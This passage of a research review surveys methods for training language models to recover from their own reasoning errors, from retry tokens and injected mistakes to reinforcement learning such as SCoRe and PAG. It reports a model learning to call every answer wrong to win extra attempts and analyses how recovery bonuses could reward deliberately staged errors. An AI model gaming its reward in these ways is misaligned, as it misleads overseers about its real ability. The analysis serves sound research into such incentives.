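Ye and colleagues conclude that retry data belongs in pretraining, and they advise against using fine-tuning to teach correction. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because fine-tuning worked when it could change all the weights, though it then used as much data as the original pretraining. LoRA hardly helped, and it did harm when its matrices were small, especially without masking.

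Real solutions seldom include mistakes, so the researchers tried a kind that was easier to produce. They named a later step of the correct solution too early and then added a BACK token. Some of these mistakes were harmless, because the order of the steps did not always matter. Training on them at a retry rate of 0.1 still raised average accuracy to 95.5%. At a rate of 0.5, accuracy fell to 74.6%, perhaps because the model had learned to abandon sound steps.

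*RetrySQL* (Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to writing database queries. GPT-4o wrote reasoning steps for 9,135 training examples, and the researchers inserted later steps as mistakes. They trained all the weights of OpenCoder 1.5B, an existing programming model. Its queries returned the right data 54.7% of the time after training on error-free steps and 58.7% with a retry rate of 0.2. All five retry rates from 0.1 to 0.5 improved the overall score, but only two improved the score on the hardest questions.

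LoRA again did badly, reaching at most 50.1%. But Raczkowska and colleagues compared this with training all the weights on error-free data, so LoRA may simply have been worse at learning to write queries. A fairer comparison would have used LoRA on error-free data too.

They also found that the model was less confident in the tokens before BACK than in those after it, and took this as evidence that it had learned to correct itself. But the training data could produce the same pattern, because randomly chosen mistakes are hard to predict. In one example, the model proposes the same step too early three times, writes BACK each time, and finally uses it as the last step. The model was trained on mistakes of this kind, so it may have learned to make them as well as to drop them.

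A study of protein fragments also supports teaching self-correction during pretraining. In *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) inserted random amino acids into the training sequences, each followed by a "reflect" token and the right amino acid. They report that the model learned to correct itself when pretraining included these corrections, but not through fine-tuning alone.

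### Inserted errors in multiplication and Sudoku

The idea tested in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) comes from self-driving cars. A driving model trained only on good driving drifted out of its lane. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera view during training and teaching the model to steer back.

Wu and colleagues tried the equivalent on three language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. To insert an error, the researchers replaced a correct step with three parts:

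1. a wrong version of the step, such as 9872 + 86380 = 106252
2. the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake"
3. the original step, 9872 + 86380 = 96252

They masked the first part and trained each model on the other two. In the training data, 80% of traces were correct and 20% contained one to four errors at random places. For comparison, they trained a second version of each model on correct traces only.

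The added errors raised accuracy by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 and Llama gained roughly 10 points and Gemma gained nothing. "Fails" in the paper's title is therefore a little strong for the accuracy results but fits the direct tests of recovery better.

In those tests, the researchers cut a trace just after its first error and had the model continue. They counted the error as recognised if the model's next step was the "mistake" sentence, and as corrected if the step after that was right. Some of the errors were synthetic, like those used in training. Others came from the version of the model trained on correct traces, so they were close to, but not strictly, the tested model's own.

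| Model and task | Measure | Synthetic errors | Errors from the version trained on correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |

On multiplication problems, Qwen2.5 often wrote that it had made a mistake but did not correct it. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the same wrong result a quarter of the time. Making its output more random did not noticeably help.

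The 8% figure also makes it unlikely that recovery explains Qwen2.5's gain on Sudoku. Even if every recognised error had led to a solved puzzle, immediate corrections would have fixed at most about 8% of the failed attempts. The model may have corrected other errors later in the trace, or learned to avoid them.

### Why coverage was not enough

Wu and colleagues tested whether their synthetic multiplication errors were unlike real ones, which could explain the result. They took 100 real errors per model, generated 10,000 synthetic errors for the same step, and looked for an exact match. They found one for 95.3% of Qwen2.5's errors, 99.0% of Gemma's and 96.0% of Llama's. They report no such check for Sudoku, so a poor match there could partly explain the fall from 94% to 8%.

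Requiring only one match in 10,000 is a lenient test, because an error that made up just 1 in 3,000 of the synthetic errors would pass about 96% of the time. But in about 70% of Qwen2.5's traces, more than 15% of the synthetic errors were identical to the real one. Rarity therefore can't explain most of Qwen2.5's drop in correction from 99% to 40%.

The more likely reason is that the inserted errors rarely fell on steps where the model tends to make mistakes. After training on correct traces, Qwen2.5 solved 92% of the multiplication problems. Each takes about seven steps, so the error rate is only about 1.2% per step if errors are independent. The researchers inserted errors at random, so about 99 in 100 fell on steps that the model would normally get right, and it could spot them by redoing the calculation. Real errors occur where the model's calculation is weak, and the same weakness can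 hide them, as noted earlier. This would also explain why the model sometimes announced a mistake and then repeated it.

It also means the test compares steps of different difficulty. Real errors come from steps that a nearly identical model has just got wrong, so those steps are harder to redo. Wu and colleagues did not measure how often the model gets these steps right when no error precedes them. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from a failure to learn correction and how much from hard arithmetic. Llama solved only 2% of the multiplication problems after training on correct traces, so lack of skill alone may explain its drop.

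### Training on the model's own failed attempts

In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used models' own errors instead of invented ones. They had two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 attempt about 3,000 mathematics problems eight times each. They cut each failed trace at half its length and had the model that produced it continue from there five times. Continuations that reached the right answer went into the training data, with the first half of the original trace masked.

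The comparison method was rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own correct attempts. Both methods used 6,000 traces. The table shows some of the results.

| | Before training | Correct attempts | Reflective Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 34.7% | 37.5% |
| 7B model, Minerva (science and mathematics) | 37.6% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| 14B model, AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 43.3% | 45.3% |
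| 14B model, Minerva | 43.8% | 47.4% | 50.7% |

Reflective Recovery scored higher on all seven benchmarks for both models, but only by 0.3 to 3.3 points. Most of the 7B model's ten-point gain on Minerva came from training on ordinary correct attempts.

Chen and colleagues report a larger advantage for Reflective Recovery with more data. When they increased the training set from 8,000 to 10,000 traces, the accuracy of training on correct attempts fell from 35.3% to 30.0% on AIME 2025, a drop they call a scaling collapse. The accuracy of Reflective Recovery also fell, from 40.0% to 33.3%, when it used only the first round of recovery data. It reached 43.3% only when the 10,000 traces included a second round, made from continuations that had failed in the first. Because these results vary so much, a difference of two or three points on AIME is weak evidence that one method is better.

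The method also doesn't check whether the first half of a failed trace contains an error. If the model went wrong only in the second half, the continuation completes a sound solution and there is no recovery. Keeping only successful continuations increases the share of such traces. For example, if half of the prefixes contained an error, and continuations succeeded 10% of the time after an error and 60% of the time otherwise, only one in seven of the kept traces would contain a recovery.

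These numbers are invented, but the concern is realistic. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) describes failed traces by Qwen3-4B that the model could often continue successfully when they were cut early, but rarely when they were cut late. A later cut should capture more errors. Chen and colleagues tried cutting at three quarters of the length, and accuracy rose on AIME 2024, stayed the same on Minerva and fell on the other five benchmarks. They suggest that the reasoning before a late cut is often too flawed to save.

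Problem difficulty could also explain part of the advantage. Recovery data come only from problems that the model failed at least once, while correct attempts include problems it always solves. Training on the second halves of correct attempts at the same problems would help separate the effect of recovery from the effect of harder problems.

Chen and colleagues count phrases as evidence of recovery. On AIME 2024, their model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 60 and 29 times for the model trained on correct attempts. As the research on "wait" showed, such counts are weak evidence of whether a model repaired anything. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) uses the more direct test described earlier, in which a model continues from failed traces cut at different points.

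Other methods make sure there is an error to correct. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) starts from computer tasks with a known fault. The model gets increasingly detailed hints about the fault until it recovers. Before training, the researchers remove reasoning that repeats the hints. The model itself produced 78.4% of the 8,577 recoveries, and a stronger model supplied the rest. *JudgeMix* (2026) collects situations in which an agent went wrong and trains it on an expert model's next action. It weights each example by a judge's verdict on what the agent would have done by itself.

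*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) extends imitation with a contrast between correcting a wrong step and continuing from it. Training makes the correction more likely and the next step of the uncorrected solution less likely. Across seven models, average accuracy was 0.1 to 2.3 points higher than with an earlier method that only teaches a model to prefer right steps to wrong ones. The new method adds a second stage to that earlier training, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

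### What explains the conflicting results

Pretraining is not essential, since Ye and colleagues also succeeded by fine-tuning all the weights. The amount of training may matter more. They trained their models on about 39 billion tokens of the medium-difficulty problems, while Wu and colleagues used at most about 41 million, roughly a thousandth as many. But RetrySQL improved accuracy with about as many training examples as Wu and colleagues used, so a gain is still possible with a small amount of data.

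Ye and colleagues also inserted their errors at random, and their training worked. In their problems, the inserted mistakes and most of the model's own are of the same kind: the solution names a quantity before computing something it depends on. The model can detect this by looking back at the text, and it can recover by naming a different quantity before it writes any wrong number. To recover in multiplication, the model has to redo the calculation that it got wrong.

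This difference between the tasks probably explains much of the conflict, but it doesn't fully explain the Sudoku result. A model can check a Sudoku move against simple rules, and there is often more than one right move, yet Qwen2.5 recognised only 8% of the realistic errors. The cause could be too little training or a poor match between synthetic and real errors. No experiment has separated these explanations by varying the task, the source of the errors and the amount of training with the same model.

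The studies also measured different things. Ye and colleagues, RetrySQL and Reflective Recovery mainly report higher accuracy, whereas Wu and colleagues tested directly whether models recovered from realistic errors. Both results can be true of the same model, as Qwen2.5's gain on Sudoku shows. A model can also learn to correct itself more often without getting better at it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B on masked examples of self-correction, then pushed it off topic by altering its internal activity. The more such examples it had seen, the more often it tried again, but its attempts were no more successful. The interference continued during the second attempt, which may have limited how well the model could correct itself.

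Retry data and the three-part edit both put the correction immediately after the error, so they teach a model to reject what it has just written, but not to find an error many steps back. Reflective Recovery's data can include such errors, but nobody has counted how many.

Training on a fixed set of a model's own failed traces brings a different problem, because the model's errors change as it learns. Kumar and colleagues found this mismatch between old and current errors in their fine-tuning baselines, so they turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on the errors it currently makes.

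## Teaching recovery by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can teach recovery without anyone writing or labelling corrections, because even an ordinary outcome reward can favour them.

### How an outcome reward favours repairs

Many developers use a method called GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. Training then makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely.

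Suppose a model attempts the problem about notebooks and pens eight times. Five attempts contain no error. The other three give the cost of the pens as 5 × 2 = 12, and one of them later corrects this. Six attempts earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, so the average is 0.75. Each right attempt is 0.25 above the average, and each wrong one is 0.75 below it. The correction appears in one right attempt, for a total of +0.25. The slip appears in that attempt and in both wrong ones, for a total of 0.25 − 0.75 − 0.75 = −1.25. Training therefore makes the slip rarer and the correction more common, even though it rewards the slip in the one attempt that recovered. (GRPO also divides these values by the group's standard deviation, which doesn't change their signs.)

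Usually, though, a model can gain more by avoiding errors than by repairing them. If it slips with probability *s* and repairs a slip with probability *q*, its chance of a right answer is

1 − *s* × (1 − *q*)

With *s* at 20% and *q* at 30%, this is 86%. Lowering *s* by one percentage point adds 0.7 points, while raising *q* by one point adds only 0.2. A better repair rate adds less as errors become rarer. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning mainly improved first answers. But some systems, such as the tool-using agents that Zhu, Jin and colleagues tested, improved mostly after errors.

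### Why fine-tuning on corrections fell short

The founding study of reinforcement learning for self-correction is by Kumar and colleagues. They wanted Gemini 1.5 Flash to get better at intrinsic self-correction, and began with two kinds of fine-tuning on the model's own answers:

- STaR kept the cases in which the model had turned a wrong first answer into a right second one, and trained on them for three rounds.
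- Pair-SFT matched wrong answers with right answers to the same problem, as if the model had revised one into the other.

Each method also had a version with added pairs of right answers, which should teach the model to leave a right answer unchanged. The table gives results on 500 competition problems. The repair and damage rates come from the transitions the paper reports.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Repair rate | Damage rate |
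|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR with right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT with right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

Training with STaR made the model slightly better at correcting wrong answers but more likely to change right answers to wrong ones. Adding training pairs in which both answers were right nearly eliminated the second problem, but it also halved the rate at which the model corrected wrong answers. When the same kind of pairs were added to Pair-SFT, the model stopped correcting wrong answers altogether.

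Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that the model trained on old errors, which differed from those it later made. As Pair-SFT continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the original model, even on problems outside the training set, but worse at correcting its own new attempts. A programming test with Gemini 1.0 Pro showed a similar gap. Pair-SFT raised its success at fixing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

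The second cause is collapse, in which the model stops making real changes to its first answer. The original model sometimes rewrote large parts of its answer, but the fine-tuned models often copied their first answer unchanged.

### Collapse and the two stages of SCoRe

Reinforcement learning on fresh attempts removes the mismatch but does not prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved together and the difference between them did not grow. The model soon learned to leave most of its answers unchanged.

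This happens because two different strategies can earn the same reward on the training problems. For example, a model that gets 90% right at first and repeats every answer scores 90% on the second attempt. So does a model that gets 60% right at first, corrects three quarters of its wrong answers and leaves the right ones unchanged. But a large model can reach 90% on the first attempt partly by memorising answers, which won't help it on new problems. Checking and correcting answers is more likely to carry over.

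Their method, SCoRe, is meant to make the second strategy easier to learn. Its first stage rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model for changing how it writes the first. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. In the mathematics runs, its weight was ten times that of the ordinary penalty used to keep training stable. The model can hardly raise its reward by improving its first answer, so it has to make useful changes in the second.

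The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second attempt is

*r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

with α set to 10. Repairing a wrong answer therefore earns 11, keeping a right answer earns 1, keeping a wrong one earns 0, and damaging a right one costs 10. The bonus counts only towards the second attempt, a setting that affects whether the model has a reason to fail at first.

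After this training, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. Revision improved mainly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones.

In one example, the model had to multiply vectors and add the results. On its first attempt, it dropped a minus sign and got −13 for one entry. On its second, it wrote out the intermediate vectors and got the correct value, 3 − 10 = −7. Kumar and colleagues observe that the trained model tends to show more steps when it redoes a calculation.

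Another of their examples shows the weakness of rewarding only the final answer. The problem requires a set of distinct integer roots whose product is 33 or −33. The second attempt finds the right set, −11, 1 and 3, but also considers a set of five roots whose product is −99 and a set of seven whose product is −3,465. Because the final answer is right, the attempt would earn the full reward for a repair despite its faulty reasoning.

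The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Reward for a single attempt only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

Removing the first stage lowered final accuracy by 3.0 points, and removing the bonus lowered it by 1.8 points, or nine problems out of 500. Ordinary training for a single attempt gave the most accurate first answers, at 61.8%. The full method's accuracy after two attempts was only 2.6 points higher.

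Revision looks better when both methods generate the same number of solutions. A majority vote among 16 solutions, each revised once, raised accuracy by 10.5 points, compared with 7.4 points for a vote among 32 independent solutions.

For programming, the researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of Python problems, MBPP, and tested it on another, HumanEval. Its accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second, while the original model's rose from 53.7% to 56.7%. The repair rate nearly doubled, from 17% to 32%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the trained model's net gain was 20 problems, compared with 5 for the original.

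### Revising only after a failed check

*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler way to avoid collapse. The model answers, writes a check of its answer that ends in a verdict, and tries again only if the verdict is "wrong". Each correct answer and each accurate verdict gets a reward of 1. Second answers also get a bonus like the one in SCoRe.

A model that has to revise every answer can safely earn a reward by repeating the right ones. Revising only after an accurate "wrong" verdict reduces this incentive to copy, because repeating a wrong answer earns nothing. In a version that checked every answer but revised it regardless of the verdict, the model quickly stopped changing its answers.

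The next table shows accuracy before and after revision. The first two models were tested on MATH500, and the third column averages four mathematics benchmarks. The SCoRe results come from Jiang and colleagues' own version, since they did not have the original code.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% → 52.4% | 28.7% → 26.6% | 32.7% → 32.8% |
| Reward for one attempt | 61.6% → 62.4% | 32.4% → 32.4% | 34.7% → 35.5% |
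| Plain reward for two attempts | 62.1% → 64.0% | 33.3% → 35.4% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| SCoRe | 61.9% → 63.9% | 32.0% → 35.2% | 34.8% → 37.4% |
| PAG | 62.2% → 65.2% | 35.1% → 36.7% | 36.3% → 38.3% |

PAG had the highest final accuracy for all three models. On the two larger models, though, revision raised accuracy more after SCoRe than after PAG, so PAG's lead there came from better first answers. Plain training for two attempts did cause collapse, with the model rarely changing its answers, but the few changes it made still raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points.

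PAG greatly improved the models' ability to notice errors. The 1.5-billion-parameter model recognised 4.4% of its wrong answers before training and 65.8% afterwards. After training, it also accepted 91.2% of its right answers. It therefore noticed a wrong answer on about 25% of problems, yet revision raised accuracy by only 3 points. Its main obstacle had shifted from noticing errors to repairing them.

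Training has to keep the rewards for answers and verdicts separate. When Jiang and colleagues let rewards from the second answer count towards the verdict before it, the model learned to call every answer wrong because this gave it another attempt. The progress bonus had little effect. It lowered final accuracy slightly on its own and raised it by half a point when the two kinds of reward were scaled separately.

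*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also trains a model to alternate between solving and checking, but begins with imitation. The examples contain up to three of the model's own wrong solutions, each followed by a check that finds it wrong, and end with a right solution. The method masks the wrong solutions and favours checks that test an answer without solving the problem again, because a second solution can repeat the same mistake.

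Reinforcement learning then uses one of two rewards. The first gives +1 or −1 for the last solution only. The second gives +1 or −1 for every solution and every verdict, and training compares each with others that came after the same sequence of successes and failures. For example, it compares a second solution after a failed first one with other such second solutions, not with easier first attempts.

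After this training, which began with 3,111 examples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 81.6% on MATH500. But training the same model on a similar number of traces from a stronger reasoning model gave 80.2%, so most of the 30-point gain doesn't require teaching this particular cycle of solving and checking.

### Starting from a wrong prefix

A model that rarely makes mistakes in training gets little practice repairing them. One remedy is to start its attempts partway through a wrong solution. This brings *s* in the earlier formula close to 1, so the model can raise its reward only by making better repairs. In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues similarly had the model revise stored first attempts from the original model.

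In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 attempted 7,500 competition problems 128 times each. On 2,147 of them, it failed between one and seven times. Such problems are almost useless for ordinary training. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 44% chance of containing no failures. Every reward in the group then equals the average, so the model learns nothing from it.

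The researchers took one failed attempt at each of these problems and cut it at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. They kept the prefix from which the model's success rate was closest to 50%, where rewards vary most. The model was then trained to continue from these prefixes, with a reward for the final answer only.

Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training reached 40.7% on the same problems and 40.9% on all 7,500 problems. Cutting every failed attempt in half reached 44.3%, almost as good as choosing the length. After the model's progress levelled off, a second round with new failures raised accuracy by another half point.

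However, ordinary training on 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty reached 44.0%. The researchers therefore also tested recovery directly, on 131 problems that every model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Each model continued from the first 30% of one of its own attempts.

| Training | No prefix | Prefix of a wrong attempt | Prefix of a right attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
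| Medium-difficulty problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Wrong prefixes | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

Unlike training on medium-difficulty problems, training on wrong prefixes clearly helped the model succeed after a bad start. But it also made the model benefit less from a good start, and the gap between right and wrong prefixes shrank from 32 points to under 19. The model seems to have learned partly to rely less on what it has already written, not only to tell good reasoning from bad.

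In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to continue from wrong solution prefixes from a weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters. They masked the prefixes and based the reward on the final answer, apart from a small adjustment for length.

The length of the prefix adapts to each problem. If ρ is the share of the wrong solution shown and *a* is the model's success rate in the latest 16 attempts, the next share is

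ρ + 0.2 × (*a* − 0.75)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 0.5. If all 16 attempts succeed, the model sees 5 percentage points more of the wrong solution next time. If only eight succeed, it sees 5 points less. Once the share for a problem stops changing much, a new problem takes its place.

This raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 39.6% with GRPO to 42.2% for the smaller model, and from 43.0% to 44.9% for the larger one. Starting from correct prefixes instead gave only 36.6% and 39.6%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from learning to recover, not from prefixes as such. Another possible explanation for the low scores is that a correct prefix makes the problem easier and takes away practice at starting a solution.

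Another comparison weakens their conclusion. The smaller model scored 40.5% with prefixes of random tokens, which contain no reasoning to repair, so about a third of the gain over GRPO came without any mistaken reasoning in the prefix. The model's responses during training were also 1.89 times as long as with GRPO, so some of the gain may come from doing more work on each problem.

The printed examples show different kinds of recovery. In one, the prefix lists possible student numbers for a school with between 150 and 200 students, treats 103 as within that range and adds up only two of the nine valid numbers. The model starts again from the basic condition and gets the right total without identifying the wrong step. In another, the prefix derives a correct equation and searches slowly for its roots. The model usefully switches to a faster method, but the prefix contained no error to repair.

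The step-level training in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*, described earlier, also starts from a wrong step but uses no fresh attempts or reward. Although the researchers call this reinforcement learning, the errors in its 8,416 examples come from a fixed dataset shared by all seven models, so the mismatch Kumar and colleagues found could arise here too.

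The gains over the untrained models were small, averaging 1.1 points on the competition problems in MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K. With GPT-4o's explanations of the errors, they averaged 1.4 and 0.9. These figures include the first stage of preference training on right and wrong steps. One Qwen2-7B model scored 53.9% on MATH before training, 55.6% after both stages, and 53.1% when the first stage was skipped.

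### Recovering from unsafe reasoning

Reasoning can also go wrong by starting to justify a harmful response. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to follow such reasoning when it appears at the start of their trace. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 responded safely to 72.2% of harmful requests, but to only 35.1% when its reasoning began with 200 words from a less safe model.

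The RECAP training method deliberately inserts flawed reasoning. Harmful requests are paired with reasoning that leads towards compliance, and harmless requests that might look risky with reasoning that leads towards refusal. The reward depends on the final response, so the model has to abandon the inserted reasoning to earn a high reward. The 5,000 training prompts included 3,000 mathematics problems with no inserted reasoning. The table compares an 8-billion-parameter distilled model before training, after DAPO (a variant of GRPO) on the same prompts, and after RECAP.

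| Test | Before | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe on harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| Same, with flawed reasoning inserted | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe on disguised harmful requests | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpful on harmless requests | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| Correct on MATH500 | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

The benefit extended beyond the exact situation in training, since the inserted reasoning in the test came from a different model and the disguised requests had nothing inserted. Inserting flawed reasoning for half of the harmful requests worked better than inserting it for all of them. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model also needs practice at starting safe reasoning by itself. Inserting safe reasoning did worse than inserting none, much as correct prefixes did in Xu and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

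*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own unsafe reasoning instead. During training, a separate guard model reads each trace and marks where it first becomes unsafe. The software stores the text up to that point and has the model continue from it in a later attempt. It discards the oldest examples as new ones come in, so the stored errors stay close to the ones the model currently makes. The reward is 1 for a safe response to a harmful request or a safe, helpful response to a harmless one, and 0 otherwise.

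In their tests with disguised harmful requests, three models gave safe responses 91.3%, 94.6% and 95.1% of the time after this training. The rates were 74.9%, 93.0% and 80.2% with RECAP, and 70.5%, 87.8% and 82.8% with DAPO. Mathematics scores stayed about the same. The method still failed often when the harm in inserted reasoning was hard to see. On one such test, two of the models gave safe responses 23.5% and 37% of the time, compared with 2% and 10.5% with RECAP.

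The trained models also more often gave a safe response after the guard had marked their reasoning as unsafe. But the same guard chose the training examples, so part of this improvement could be specific to the errors it detects.

These gains do not show that similar training would work as well in mathematics. A model can usually refuse once it notices that it is reasoning towards a harmful answer, but after noticing a mathematical error it still has to find the right answer, which it may be unable to do.

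### How well the training carries over

Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed set of errors from outside the model covers too few of the mistakes it will make. In mathematics, however, Xu and colleagues reached 42.2% accuracy by training with a weaker model's errors and 40.7% with the trained model's own. The results are compatible because Xu and colleagues collected the model's own errors once, before training, so that set was fixed too. These errors were at first much more disruptive than the weaker model's, but late in training they lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points, compared with 3.9 for the weaker model's. Neither study compared continually updated errors from the model itself with a weaker model's errors in mathematics.

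Training on another model's errors can still be useful. Xu and colleagues also tested their method on simulated household tasks. During training, the agent started after a weaker model's actions. In environments it had not seen in training, its success rate was 88.1%, compared with 79.9% with GRPO. The agent started these tests from the beginning of the task, so the benefit was not limited to continuing from another model's mistakes.

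SCoRe's programming results give the clearest evidence that training a model on its own errors also helps it repair another model's. After this training, the model fixed 60.6% of another model's faulty programs, about as many as after Pair-SFT. But only SCoRe also made the model better at revising its own programs. Success at repairing another model's errors is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can repair its own.

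### Recovery or better first attempts

Much of the accuracy gain from these methods comes from better first attempts. In mathematics, SCoRe's final accuracy was 11.8 points higher than the original model's first-attempt accuracy, with 7.4 points coming from better first attempts and 4.4 from revision. PAG improved first attempts by 3.6 to 9.0 points, while revision added 1.6 to 3.0. In programming, however, SCoRe's first attempts were slightly worse than the original model's, and the whole gain came from revision.

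A better first attempt may include recovery within the trace. Kumar and colleagues noticed that their trained model sometimes corrected itself before finishing its first answer, but they did not measure how often. For training from wrong prefixes, the controls with medium-difficulty problems and random tokens show that at least some of the gain in ordinary accuracy does not require practice at repairing errors.

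Flagging more errors doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* compares S²R with training on step preferences, using Llama-3.1-8B. The S²R model flagged 54.6% of wrong steps but scored 48.7% on MATH, below the untrained model's 50.4%. The model trained on step preferences flagged only 33.2% of wrong steps but scored 51.0%.

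## Whether rewarding recovery invites staged errors

An outcome reward gives no extra reward for a repair, so developers who want to favour recovery more strongly can add a recovery bonus, which rewards moving from a wrong state to a right one. A model may then earn more reward by making an error and fixing it than by making no error. An error made because correcting it earns reward is called a staged error.

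In the problem about notebooks and pens, a staged error might read "5 × 2 = 12. Wait, that should be 10." Training can produce such errors without the model planning them, because it makes high-scoring text more likely, whatever the reason for the score.

The earlier example of eight attempts at this problem shows how rewarding recovery could encourage errors. Five attempts contained no error, one slipped and recovered, and two slipped and ended with a wrong answer. With an outcome reward alone, the slip's total was −1.25, so training made it rarer. If the trace that recovered also gets a bonus *b*, the average reward rises to (6 + *b*) ÷ 8 and the slip's total becomes −1.25 + 0.625 × *b*. Any bonus above 2 then makes the slip more common. If the model had repaired two of the three slips, a bonus above 0.5 would have been enough. A bonus too small to encourage slips early in training can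 therefore start to encourage them as the model gets better at repairs.

### The incentive with two attempts

The two-attempt reward in SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues' method, is simple enough for an exact calculation. The calculation is original to this report.

As before, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first attempt earns *r*₁, and the second earns *r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁). In reinforcement learning, an action can also get credit for rewards that come after it, multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The credit for the first attempt is then

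*r*₁ + γ[*r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁)] = (1 − γα)*r*₁ + γ(1 + α)*r*₂

If the second answer will be right either way, the first answer affects only the (1 − γα)*r*₁ term. Its coefficient is negative when γα exceeds 1, so a wrong first answer then receives more reward than a right one. The table shows the credit for the first attempt under three settings.

| First answer → second answer | α = 10, γ = 1 | α = 10, γ = 0 | α = 1, γ = 0.8 |
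|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 11 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Right → right | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | −9 | 1 | 0.2 |

Kumar and colleagues used the middle setting, with the discount factor γ at 0, so the first attempt gets no credit for the repair and a wrong first answer only loses reward. They mention this in an appendix, where a reader who copies the bonus could easily miss it. With α at 10, if the repair is certain, any γ above 0.1 means that a wrong first answer earns more reward overall than a correct one.

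With the setting in the last column, the model collapsed into repeating its first answers. This result doesn't show whether a model would learn to stage errors, because γα was only 0.8 and a right first answer still earned more reward than a wrong one corrected later.

### The risk of failing to repair

Erring first is a gamble if the model may fail to repair the error. Let *k* be the chance of a right second answer after a right first one, and *q* the chance after a wrong first one. Erring first pays if

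*k* − *q* < (γα − 1) ÷ (γ(1 + α))

With γ at 1 and α at 10, the right-hand side is 9/11, or about 0.82. A wrong first answer therefore earns a higher expected reward unless a right first answer raises the chance of a right second one by at least about 82 percentage points.

Kumar and colleagues' mathematics results show how demanding this is. Before SCoRe training, the Gemini model kept 70% of its right first answers (*k*) and corrected 9.7% of its wrong ones (*q*), a gap of only 60 points. With γ at 1, right first answers would have earned −1.3 on average and wrong ones +1.1, so training would at first have favoured wrong first answers, even though none were deliberate. After SCoRe, *k* was 97.7% and *q* was 14.5%, a gap of 83 points, and the average rewards would have been nearly equal, at 1.7 for right first answers and 1.6 for wrong ones.

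These averages probably make staging look less rewarding than it would be. Right first answers are more common on easy problems, which widens the gap between *k* and *q*, but training often compares attempts at the same problem. A staged error should also be easier to repair than a genuine one, because the model could have answered correctly. If *q* were as high as *k*, making an error first would earn 9 more than answering correctly straight away.

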